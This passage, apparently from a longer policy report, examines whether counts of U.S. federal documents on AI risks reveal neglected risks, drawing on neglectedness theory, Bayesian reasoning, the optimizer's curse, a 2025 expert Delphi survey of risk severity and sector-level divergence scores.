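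Existing laws can also make enforcement staff more valuable. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, someone who works on 80,000 Hours' framework suggests calculating a field's effective resources by multiplying the square root of its funding by the square root of its talent. With 100 units of funding and 4 people, effective resources are 20, and a fifth person adds about 2.4. With 400 units of funding, the fifth person adds about 4.7. Laws and inspectors may work together in a similar way. If so, a risk with many detailed laws and few inspectors would be a good place to add inspectors, even though a gap analysis would rank it as well covered.

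Feng thinks returns usually follow an S-curve in practice, with progress that is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Feng's main example is solar power, which supplies about 7% of the world's electricity. Renewable energy, most of it solar, attracted \$386 billion of investment in the first half of 2025. Feng argues that more investment in solar still lowers costs and supports other work, such as building grid storage. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that another dollar does more good in solar than in geothermal energy, which receives much less investment.

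How often returns increase is an open question. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* says that competition pushes firms to expand until their returns stop increasing, but that charitable projects probably don't face the same pressure. A commenter replied that returns diminish on average, and cited research on how many scientists it takes to double an output. The author answered that absolute gains matter more than doublings. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. The commenter is at least partly right about risk reduction, because nobody can remove more than 100% of a risk, so returns must eventually fall. But they may rise first, and the least-covered risks are the most likely to be at that early stage.

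*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) replies that the formal framework never assumed diminishing returns. Its function can have any shape, including one that starts to flatten only after setup is complete. This is correct, but as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, this flexibility means that the identity alone gives no information about future work. The usual added assumption is that importance and tractability stay constant as effort grows. That assumption fails in the table above, where tractability is zero before enforcement starts and positive afterwards.

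### Screening a long list

Neglectedness can still have a more modest use, as a quick way to choose which problems to study. *Against neglectedness* says that defenders often describe it this way and finds some truth in that, but criticizes 80,000 Hours for giving neglectedness the same weight as the other two factors. The post's example is 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change, which listed about \$8 billion a year of U.S. government spending as an argument against working on the problem.

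Gap analyses are good for screening, where even a weak signal helps. If 6 of the 24 risk subdomains were neglected and a team could study only five, a random choice would include 1.25 of the six on average. If choosing the five least-covered subdomains raised that average to 2.5, the team would study twice as many neglected subdomains but still miss more than half of them. Since the missed ones would have higher counts, a high count is a poor reason to drop a risk permanently.

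*Against neglectedness* also argues that even a brief look at a problem provides much better evidence than its neglectedness. Brief looks at all 1,725 individual risks in the MIT repository would take years, so a quick filter is necessary there. But one person could spend two days on each of the 24 subdomains in about ten weeks. An organization deciding where to spend millions can spare that time, and can use the counts to decide which subdomains to read about first, without excluding any.

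*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a further defense, arguing that logarithmic returns limit how much tractability varies. If it varied without limit, low effort would never be enough to favor one problem over another. Suppose one doubling of resources gives a problem a 10% chance of being solved. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The author thinks most solvable problems do better than this, and estimates that tractability usually spans two or three orders of magnitude among the problems people take time to analyze.

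A large enough difference in effort could therefore outweigh any likely difference in tractability. The 37-fold difference in federal mentions between AI system security and multi-agent risks is too small to do so, since the post's range for tractability is at least a hundredfold.

### Documents are a poor measure of effort

In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) distinguishes three meanings of "neglected". It can mean that more resources would lead to more promising work, that someone cares about a problem much more than the rest of society does, or that few people or dollars are now devoted to it. Only the first meaning bears directly on marginal value. Oesterheld expects people to use the other two because they are easier to measure, but argues that converting them into the first is difficult because return curves differ in scale and shape. A gap analysis requires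 a further conversion because it starts from documents rather than people or dollars.

The framework's $R$ is effort, and documents are one product of effort. If a risk receives effort $R$ and each unit of effort yields $k$ documents, the count is $M = kR$. The ratio of effort between security (S) and multi-agent risks (A) is then

$$\frac{R_S}{R_A} = \frac{M_S}{M_A} \times \frac{k_A}{k_S}$$

The ratio of document counts matches the ratio of effort only if both kinds of work produce documents at the same rate, and they probably don't. Security is addressed in defense bills and procurement rules, which AGORA splits into many separate documents, while much of the work on multi-agent risks is probably research that never reaches Congress. If security work produces ten times as many federal documents per unit of effort as multi-agent work, it receives about 4 times as much effort, not 37 times.

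Coverage and spending also change differently over time. A drafter can add two sentences about a risk in an hour, and the document stays in the count for years. If an agency then spends a decade enforcing those provisions, the count doesn't rise unless the agency publishes more rules. The gap between coverage and spending is therefore likely to be widest for mature laws, where most of the money goes to enforcement.

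Oesterheld also lists future contributions and the scope of a problem as complications. A snapshot of documents misses planned work, such as a research program that a funder has approved but not announced. If that program would take the easiest steps anyway, someone who enters the field because it looks empty may achieve less than expected.

Scope affects the counts even more directly, because whoever writes the taxonomy decides how finely to divide the risks. If someone split AI system security into 40 narrower risks and divided its 332 documents evenly among them, each would have about 8 documents, fewer than multi-agent risks have now. All 40 would look like gaps, even though the amount of work on them hadn't changed.

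Finally, a total can include efforts that cancel each other out. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of climate activists who campaign for nuclear power and others who campaign against it. Both groups make climate change look less neglected, even if neither achieves anything. Similarly, a bill that requires safety tests for AI agents and a bill that forbids states from requiring them could both discuss multi-agent risks in detail. Each would then add one to the count of documents with good coverage.

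## Is the absence of coverage evidence that a risk does not deserve it?

Absence of coverage is some evidence that a risk deserves little dedicated effort, because competent people may have looked at it and decided against acting. The strength of this evidence depends on whether anyone did look and what they stood to gain by acting.

The federal count gives this argument some support. Any of the 535 members of Congress can introduce a bill, and AGORA includes failed bills as well as laws. If a risk appears in none of the 684 documents, neither those members nor the agencies in the archive have mentioned it, even briefly. Politicians also like to be first on a subject, so one might expect somebody to have raised a serious risk by now.

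### When other people have already looked

In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), co-founder Holden Karnofsky makes the same argument about charity. In an efficient financial market, traders spot profitable opportunities so quickly that outsiders rarely do better than average. Karnofsky asks how quickly donors spot opportunities to do good. He treats efficiency as a matter of degree: the harder and more cleverly others search, the more talent and dedication it takes to find something they missed.

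GiveWell at first believed that donors mostly fund good stories, which would leave many excellent but dull projects without money. It became less sure after investigating causes it had expected to find empty. In 2012 it took an interest in meta-research, the study of how research works and how to improve it. It could not initially identify any major foundation in the field, but later found several. Other funders were supporting meta-research within a particular science without calling it that. Tens of millions of dollars were also already going into detecting asteroids, even though asteroid impacts had seemed far-fetched enough for everyone to ignore. Karnofsky concluded that it is nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone ignores, though many areas may be underfunded.

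His explanation is that many people want to work on whatever others have missed. Foundation staff told GiveWell that this motive influences them. If enough people have it, some will end up working in the empty areas, even if nobody systematically compares all causes.

Karnofsky thought that a great deal of money goes to causes far worse than the best ones, and *How efficient is the charitable market* corrects readers who took him to have shown that charity is efficient. He did give up hope of an easy way to tell which areas are underfunded, and he saw "no substitute for doing the legwork" of finding out who works on them. For AI risks, the legwork includes looking under other names. People who study how pricing algorithms collude, for instance, may think of their subject as antitrust and never use the term "multi-agent risks".

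*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* puts the argument into a simple model with logarithmic returns. It splits the combined importance and tractability of a cause into a part that the analyst can see, $s$, and a part that the analyst cannot see, $u$. If other people already spend $R$ on the cause, then

$$\text{marginal value} = \frac{s + u}{R}$$

Two risks, C and D, look equally good to an analyst, with $s = 10$ for each. C receives 50 units of effort and D receives 5. If other people distribute effort at random, $u$ averages zero, and another unit is worth 0.2 on C and 2 on D. But if other people share the analyst's values, know the true totals and put effort where it does the most good, they will have shifted it until another unit is worth the same everywhere. If another unit is worth 0.2 on C, it is also worth 0.2 on D. The true total for D must then be 1, not 10,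 and the low effort on D was a clue that the analyst had missed something. A risk that received no effort from such well-informed people would be a worse choice than either.

Real legislators fall between these extremes, so low effort is a weaker sign of high value than diminishing returns alone would suggest. It is a good sign only when effort is low for reasons unrelated to importance or tractability. The post therefore recommends looking for such reasons directly, and its main example is a difference in values. Someone who cares about a group that most funders disregard can predict that the group will receive too little by that person's standards, even if the funders are well informed.

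In the comments on GiveWell's post, Brian Tomasik points out that few people care about insect suffering nearly as much as about the suffering of large animals, so anyone who does will find the charitable market much less efficient. Karnofsky agrees, but adds that holding values so different from everyone else's is a reason to doubt them, though not an overwhelming one. The same applies to someone who believes that AI systems may have interests. They can easily explain why no federal document mentions AI welfare, but the strength of that explanation depends on how well supported their belief is.

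### Why people leave serious risks alone

A legislator may have little reason to act if the harm falls on people who cannot vote for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure "decisionmaker is not beneficiary" in *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. People without a vote include foreigners and a much larger group, future people. According to a text published by the Australian Treasury (2026), roughly 100 billion humans have lived so far, and possibly trillions are still to come. A legislature could serve its present voters very well and still ignore a risk to all of these people. This cause of neglect does not depend on how large the harm is, and it depends little on how hard the harm is to prevent.

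Collective-action problems are less clear-cut. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* describes protection against such risks as a global public good, which markets undersupply and which often requires many governments to cooperate. In an invented example, a safety measure costs \$10 billion and avoids \$50 billion of harm, spread equally over ten countries. The measure is worth buying for the world as a whole, but each country would gain only \$5 billion, so none will pay for it alone. The silence of all ten legislatures is no evidence that the harm is small. It does suggest that the risk is less tractable, because an outsider who wants to help must organize an agreement among ten governments.

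A risk can go unaddressed when responsibility for it is split among agencies. If three agencies each start work on a new rule only when losses in their own field reach \$100 million a year, none of them will act on a risk that costs \$80 million a year in each field, even though the total is \$240 million. Hung and colleagues found thin coverage where nobody is clearly responsible, which fits this pattern.

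People also underestimate dangers they have not experienced. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research on why people refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidizes it. Residents of flood plains seemed to be "prisoners of their experience", and treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst possible. He also cites a study of two newspapers, which found that people's errors in estimating the probability of different causes of death correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with how selectively the papers reported those deaths.

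Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, extends this argument to rare catastrophes. He attributes their neglect partly to an "unavailability heuristic" (people disregard what they cannot recall), "mass numbing" (concern fails to keep up with the number of victims) and a lack of legal deterrence. The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. He thinks the best case for acting early is that society cannot learn from experience with these catastrophes, since it may not survive the first one.

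Wiener's argument covers only some of the gaps in the federal documents. Inequality and environmental harm develop gradually, and legislators have long experience with both, so their low counts need another explanation. For the archive as a whole, the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the pattern may reflect how mature each topic is in policy debates, whether technical or legal frameworks exist for it, and how well it fits established regulatory concepts. A topic can easily be important before policy debate about it has matured. A lack of frameworks is harder to interpret, because it also makes the risk harder to reduce, which could be a reason to give it lower priority.

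Lobbying is another possible cause. A commenter on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* cited research on the subject, and the post's author read it as finding that lobbying works better on issues with little public attention. If so, companies would find it easiest to block rules on risks few people have heard of. But defeated bills stay in AGORA, so lobbying can lower the federal count only if it stops members of Congress from introducing bills or persuades them to leave the risk out. It is therefore more likely to explain a gap in enacted law than a gap in the whole archive.

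Publicity can also lead legislators to cover risks that don't deserve it. In *Availability cascades*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein discuss what they regard as mass scares about minor risks, including those over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and the crash of TWA Flight 800.

Some of these causes last longer than others. Neglect that comes from novelty may end once the danger becomes visible. For example, U.S. government spending on biodefense rose from about \$50 million in 2000 to \$1.09 billion in 2010, according to Alfred P. Sloan Foundation figures quoted by GiveWell. Future people, by contrast, cannot vote in the present, however well everyone understands the risks to them.

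### How much silence should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how these causes affect the inference. The numbers here are only illustrative. Of 100 listed risks, 30 deserve dedicated coverage and 70 don't. Institutions leave 90% of the undeserving risks uncovered, which makes 63. If they also leave 40% of the deserving ones uncovered, that adds 12. An uncovered risk therefore has a 12 in 75 chance of being a deserving one:

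$$P(\text{deserving} \mid \text{uncovered}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = 0.16$$

The lack of coverage has cut the probability substantially, from 30% to 16%. But if institutions miss 80% of the deserving risks, the probability falls only to 28%. The table shows two more cases.

| How institutions behave | Deserving risks left uncovered | Undeserving risks left uncovered | Chance that an uncovered risk is deserving |
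|---|---|---|---|
| They find most deserving risks | 40% | 90% | 16% |
| They miss most deserving risks | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| They have not considered any of the risks | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| They miss most deserving risks and often respond to scares about minor ones | 80% | 60% | 36% |

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two middle columns. If nobody has considered the risks, the ratio is 1 and a lack of coverage is not evidence either way. In the last row, a lack of coverage makes it slightly more likely that a risk deserves attention, because institutions that follow the headlines cover minor risks more readily than serious ones.

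Silence from a second institution adds evidence only if that institution made its own judgment. With the figures in the first row, if two institutions independently pass over a risk, the probability that it deserves coverage falls to about 8%. If the second copies the first, the probability stays at 16%. The 684 federal documents represent far fewer than 684 separate judgments, because many of their drafters worked in the same few committees and agencies, read the same reports, and would have missed a new risk for the same reason.

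Even a 16% chance that an uncovered risk deserves attention may be enough to justify a closer look. If finding a deserving risk is worth 20 times the effort of a review, then reviewing an uncovered risk returns 3.2 times that effort on average. The absence of coverage is a better reason to delay funding work on a risk than to avoid investigating it.

### Searching a long list for a neglected risk

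An analyst who compares many risks and picks the one with the highest estimated value will probably overestimate it, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the risk that ranks highest is likely to be one whose value the analyst's errors inflated. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. The same calculation gives about 1.9 for 24 options, the number of risk subdomains in the MIT repository, and about 3.4 for 1,725 options, the number of individual risks in it.

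The option with the highest estimate can still be the best one, even if, as a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out, it is a mistake to expect as much from it as the estimate suggests. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* raises a worse possibility, citing a paper by Denrell and Liu. If some estimates are much less reliable than others, picking the highest can predictably select the wrong option. For example, one well-studied risk might have a true value of 2, which the analyst estimates correctly, while ten poorly studied risks have a true value of 0 and estimates with a standard deviation of 2. At least one of the ten will have a higher estimate than the well-studied risk more than 80% of the time.

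Searching for neglected risks also tends to turn up risks the analyst has overestimated. A risk seems neglected when the analyst thinks it deserves far more effort than it gets, either because institutions underestimate it or because the analyst overestimates it. If a risk appears to deserve sixteen times its present effort, and the analyst and the institutions make independent errors of similar size, the best guess is that both contributed equally to the gap. The analyst has then overestimated the risk fourfold, and it really deserves four times its present effort. That figure falls to about 1.7 times if the analyst's errors are typically twice as large, counted in doublings, and rises to about nine times if the institutions' errors are. An institution that never considered the risk can be very far off, so in that case most of the apparent gap is probably real.

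Uncertainty can also keep a risk near the top of the list. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* describes someone who hears about a few possible catastrophes and gives each a 10% chance of being a major threat. A clear answer would be reassuring in nine cases out of ten. Researchers eventually get clear answers about some risks, such as overpopulation, which worried many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s. Risks that are hard to study stay at 10%, so they end up looking like the biggest threats. Several of the least-covered AI risks are hard to study.

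The post argues that it can still be rational to worry most about the hard cases. It compares them to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being one that pays out. If research shows that one almost certainly doesn't pay out and reveals nothing about the other, a sensible gambler plays the other. One commenter thought 10% was far too high a starting probability for every danger that sounds alarming at first. If 99 out of 100 such dangers later fall to 1% and the last proves certain, the right starting probability is about 2%. This objection matters more for a gap analysis than for the post, which considers only a handful of the most plausible threats to human survival.

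### Finding out why a risk is uncovered

It is easy to invent a cynical explanation for why a risk gets no coverage, so any such explanation needs to be tested. In *Living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky discusses Omegaven, an intravenous product for infants that for a time nobody could legally sell across U.S. state lines, while babies died of liver damage. The cynical explanation that the parents didn't really care can be tested, because it implies that few of them would have gone to much trouble to get Omegaven. In fact, some drove for hours every month to buy it from a hospital in Boston. Yudkowsky warns that people who skip such checks will see failure even where there is none.

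The table lists similar checks for an uncovered AI risk, including checks for the three reasons that would justify leaving it alone. The lack of coverage may have several causes at once.

| Cause of the silence | Sign that it is at work | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on outsiders or future people | Legislators act quickly on similar harms to their own voters | Their own voters would bear most of the harm |
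| Collective-action problem | Governments call for joint action but delay their own rules until others commit | One country could protect itself cheaply and has not done so |
| Split mandates | Agencies refer complaints to one another, and documents mention the risk without setting out a procedure | One agency has a clear mandate and enough staff, and has still left the risk alone |
| Novelty or lack of experience | Experts worry more than the public, and mentions rise soon after specialists name the risk | Legislators have heard detailed warnings for many years |
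| Lobbying | Provisions disappear from drafts after companies object, or proposed bills cover the risk and enacted laws do not | No organized group would lose anything from a rule |
| Low importance | Independent estimates put the harm low, and insurers who would have to pay for it show little concern | People with opposing interests agree that the harm is large |
| Low tractability | Specialists who consider the harm serious cannot name a measure worth funding, or earlier attempts failed | Another country or industry has already reduced the same harm |
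| General mechanisms already work | Courts and regulators resolve cases under older laws | Victims lose their cases because no existing rule applies |

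## How can a gap analysis take the importance of each risk into account?

A gap analysis can account for importance by comparing the coverage of each risk with an independent estimate of the harm it could do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates from 272 experts for the same 24 risk subdomains as the federal counts. Hung and colleagues combined some of these estimates with their counts, but the combined scores rank sectors of the economy, so ranking the risks requires a different comparison.

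### How the experts rated the risks

The estimates come from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. This can clear up misunderstandings, so the disagreements that remain are more likely to be real. For example, one expert first thought schools and universities were minimally vulnerable to multi-agent risks, then switched to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

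The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from North America or Europe. Each had at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Most worked at universities or other research organizations, and 4% worked at frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues report that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

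For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They first assumed "business as usual", in which governments and companies continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. They then did the same for a scenario with cost-effective mitigations, which is more relevant to tractability. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and this table shows two of them.

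| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under \$10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | \$10,000 to \$1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | \$1 million to \$100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | \$100 million to \$10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | \$100 billion or more |

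The other kinds of harm include loss of privacy, environmental damage and damage to democracy. For democracy, level 5 means global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

If $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$, the expected severity of a risk is the average level, weighted by probability:

$$\text{expected severity} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_k$$

*Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for severity levels 1 to 5. Its expected severity is 2.55, about halfway between minor and substantial.

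### Which risks the experts considered most severe

The next table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives the number of experts who claimed knowledge of each field.

| Risk subdomain | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
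| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding these probabilities because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event.

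Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, but they use 10% only as a reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Even if these frameworks are right and all 18 risks demand action, the 10% level doesn't help a government decide where to start.

### Can these estimates rank the risks?

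The five highest mean severities are so close together that their order means very little. The difference between 3.44 and 3.49 is equivalent to an expert moving 5 of the 100 points up one level, for instance from substantial to severe. The intervals for the probability of catastrophe also overlap heavily, and all five include 17% and 18%.

Mean severity is also a poor measure of a risk's importance, meaning the harm that removing it would avoid. Financial losses grow roughly a hundredfold with each level of the scale, and by even more at the step to catastrophe. Suppose the experts are certain that risk E will cause severe harm (level 4), and think risk F has an even chance of causing substantial harm (level 3) or catastrophic harm (level 5). Both risks have a mean severity of 4. But if typical losses are \$10 million at level 3, \$1 billion at level 4 and \$1 trillion at level 5, the expected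 loss is \$1 billion for E and about \$500 billion for F.

The probability of catastrophe is the better measure for this purpose, since nearly all of the expected loss comes from level 5. It separates the top five risks a little more, with the highest 1.7 times the lowest. Across the whole list, the probabilities seem to range from a little over 5% to about 22%. 80,000 Hours would call this difference of little more than fourfold a close comparison.

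### Specialists judging their own fields

The experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed knowledge of that field, and on average they claimed about eight of the 24. The number of experts per risk ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. The ranking would still be correct if every group overestimated its own risk by the same factor, but if only one group overestimated its risk by a factor of two, that risk could move from the 10% line almost to the top of the list.

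Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also mention research in which experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. They chose specialists anyway because judging 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is a reasonable defense, but some groups may still exaggerate more than others.

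One question avoided the problem because all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and could choose up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was cyberattacks and weapons (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) each received 21.6%. Only three of these five risks are also in the top five by severity.

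Overreliance on AI ranks 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may seem more prominent to them, or that the severity scale misses something the experts care about. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, because people can worry that users everywhere will become emotionally dependent on chatbots without expecting a million deaths or \$100 billion in losses.

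Neither list is clearly better for a gap analysis. The severity ratings come from people who know the field and had to consider different levels of harm, but everyone who answered the concern question compared the same risks. Power centralization, dangerous capabilities, and cyberattacks and weapons are near the top of both lists, so the evidence that these three are important is stronger than the evidence for any exact order.

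### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues reply that the definitions are too different for a direct comparison. Their scale requires one million deaths or an equivalent harm, while one tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least about 800 million people. They add that their estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This is a loose standard, since an estimate of 2.2% would be consistent with 21.5%.

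The financial threshold probably explains much of the difference. A loss of \$100 billion is about a thousandth of the world economy's annual output, and some experts may have reached it by adding up ordinary losses. One wrote that it would be very hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below \$20 billion a year, which comes to \$100 billion over five years. An expert who reasons this way can expect a "catastrophe" without expecting any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at \$10 billion but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cost more than that each year.

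The scale also puts a million deaths at the same level as a \$100 billion loss, which would value a life at \$100,000. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and say that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the ratings could understate the importance of power centralization relative to fraud, even if both groups of experts gave accurate probabilities.

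The risks also overlap, so an analyst who treats each probability as a separate amount of harm will count some of the same harm more than once. If an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon, the harm could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics matter mostly because a race between developers makes other harms more likely. One expert similarly described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own.

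The five-year limit leaves out any harm after September 2030. This could make risks that are still developing look less important than they are. One expert who rated AI welfare expected catastrophically bad decisions about AI rights to become reasonably likely only in the 2030s.

The AI welfare ratings have a more basic problem, which is that none of the ten kinds of harm included harm to AI systems. The experts had to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. Some considered whether AI systems could suffer, while others considered the damage people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems can suffer. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main figures and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

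### Scores that compare vulnerability with coverage

Hung and colleagues used the Delphi study's vulnerability ratings in their comparison, not its severity ratings. Experts had rated the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors to each risk from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). Vulnerability here combines how much a sector depends on AI systems with how badly it would be harmed.

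For each pair of a risk and a sector, they take the median rating $v$ and convert it to a number between 0 and 1. They then subtract the sector share, which is the proportion of documents on the risk that also mention the sector:

$$\text{attention divergence} = \frac{v - 1}{4} - \frac{\text{documents that mention both the risk and the sector}}{\text{documents that mention the risk}}$$

Experts gave finance and insurance a 5 for vulnerability to fraud and scams, which converts to 1.0. Finance appears in 20% of the federal documents that mention fraud. The attention divergence is therefore $1.0 - 0.20 = 0.80$, close to the maximum of 1.

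The 20% may need checking, because Hung and colleagues appear to have mixed up two risks. Their table of document counts puts the definition of fraud next to the name of cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa. They also number the two risks in the opposite order from the Delphi study. If only the definitions are misplaced, the calculation is unaffected. If the names are attached to the wrong counts, the 20% describes documents about cyberattacks and weapons.

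A second version, the integrated governance divergence, also considers how detailed the documents are. Let $s$ be the sector share and $D$ the proportion of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that give good coverage. Hung and colleagues first adjust the depth so that it can't fall below 0.1, then combine it with the share:

$$D' = 0.1 + 0.9D, \qquad \text{integrated divergence} = \frac{v-1}{4} - \sqrt{s \times D'}$$

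Without the minimum, a sector with many brief mentions would get the same score as one with no mentions at all. For finance and fraud, suppose a quarter of the shared documents gave good coverage. Then $D'$ would be 0.325, combined coverage would be $\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.325} \approx 0.25$, and the divergence would fall from 0.80 to about 0.75. If none of the documents gave good coverage, the divergence would rise to 0.86.

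To get one score for each sector, Hung and colleagues take the root mean square of its 24 divergences $d_i$, which means squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root:

$$\text{sector score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24} d_i^2}$$

This gives extra weight to large divergences. A sector with a divergence of 0.5 for every risk scores 0.5. Another sector with 0.9 for half the risks and 0.1 for the rest has the same average but scores 0.64.

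### Results for finance and health care

The finance and insurance sector has the largest attention divergence of the 14 sectors. Experts gave it a median vulnerability rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but it appears in less than 30% of the documents on any of the seven broad risk domains. If it appeared in 30% of the documents on each of those 17 risks, it would score about 0.59 even with no divergence on the other seven. Public administration has one of the smallest divergences because documents mention it often and experts rated it less vulnerable.

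Finance and health care have the two highest scores when Hung and colleagues include depth. The divergences for the information sector and national security also widen. This happens because combined coverage is lower than the sector share whenever the adjusted depth is lower than that share. A sector that appears in many documents therefore needs detailed treatment in many of them to keep its score from rising.

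The result for finance is fairly stable, but the one for health care is less so. When Hung and colleagues repeated the calculation with a minimum depth of 0.05 instead of 0.1, health care and national security swapped ranks. Health care's position in the top two depends on a constant with no obvious correct value.

A high score is also weaker evidence of a gap in finance than it may seem. One Delphi participant attributed the sector's high vulnerability partly to its "regulatory exposure from AI system failures". If other experts reasoned the same way, existing financial regulation raised the vulnerability rating, but most of that regulation did not count towards coverage because AGORA leaves it out.

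### What the scores leave out

Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most of the divergences are positive because of how the formula works. For a sector rated 5, the divergence reaches zero only if every document on the risk mentions that sector. For a sector rated 3, half of the documents must mention it. If all 14 sectors were rated only 3, a document would have to mention seven sectors on average to bring every divergence to zero. Hung and colleagues' counts give an average of about 3.9. They therefore advise using the scores only to rank sectors, since a vulnerability rating and a share of documents measure different things.

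Squaring also hides the difference between too little attention and too much. Suppose public administration has a rating of 3 for a risk and appears in 80% of the documents on it. The divergence is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, which adds as much to the sector's score as $+0.3$ would. A sector with $+0.5$ for half the risks and $-0.5$ for the others would score 0.5, the same as a sector with $+0.5$ for all of them.

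The biggest limitation for finding neglected risks is that the scores compare sectors. They do not even reflect how often documents mention a risk, because the sector share counts only documents that mention it. About 32 of the 160 documents on fraud mention finance, a share of 20%. If 2 of the 9 documents on multi-agent risks mentioned finance, the share would be 22%. With the same vulnerability rating, the divergence would then be slightly smaller for multi-agent risks, even though far fewer documents cover them.

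Vulnerability also differs from importance, because a small sector can be extremely vulnerable to a risk that would do little harm to the country as a whole. The ratings may not distinguish much between risks within a sector either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that many sectors are exposed to overlapping risks and does not find a unique set for each.

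The scores include AI welfare, even though Saeri and colleagues excluded it from their own figures on sectors. No document mentions AI welfare, so its sector share is undefined (zero divided by zero). Hung and colleagues treat this as no coverage and add the full vulnerability rating to each sector's score. Those ratings are hard to interpret because the survey asked about vulnerable human sectors and had no option for AI systems. One expert considered only general-purpose AI developers vulnerable, reasoning that they would be responsible for creating a conscious being.

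This has little effect on the ranking. Suppose a sector scores 0.60 on the other 23 risks. Adding AI welfare with a rating of 1 lowers its score to about 0.59, and a rating of 3 leaves it at about 0.60. When Hung and colleagues removed AI welfare altogether, only a few sectors with similar scores changed places, and finance still had the largest attention divergence.

### Comparing severity and coverage directly

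For decisions about risks, it is simpler to compare the experts' estimates with the number of documents on each risk. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management that Saeri and colleagues cite, advises putting effort into risks in proportion to their expected harm. This rule is right if returns are logarithmic and all the risks are equally tractable. The next table applies it to the five most severe risks, using the probability of catastrophe as a rough measure of expected harm and mentions as an even rougher measure of effort.

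| Risk subdomain | Probability of catastrophe | Federal documents that mention it | Mentions per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 5.7 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 | 15.1 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 112 | 5.3 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 21 | 1.2 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 91 | 7.1 |

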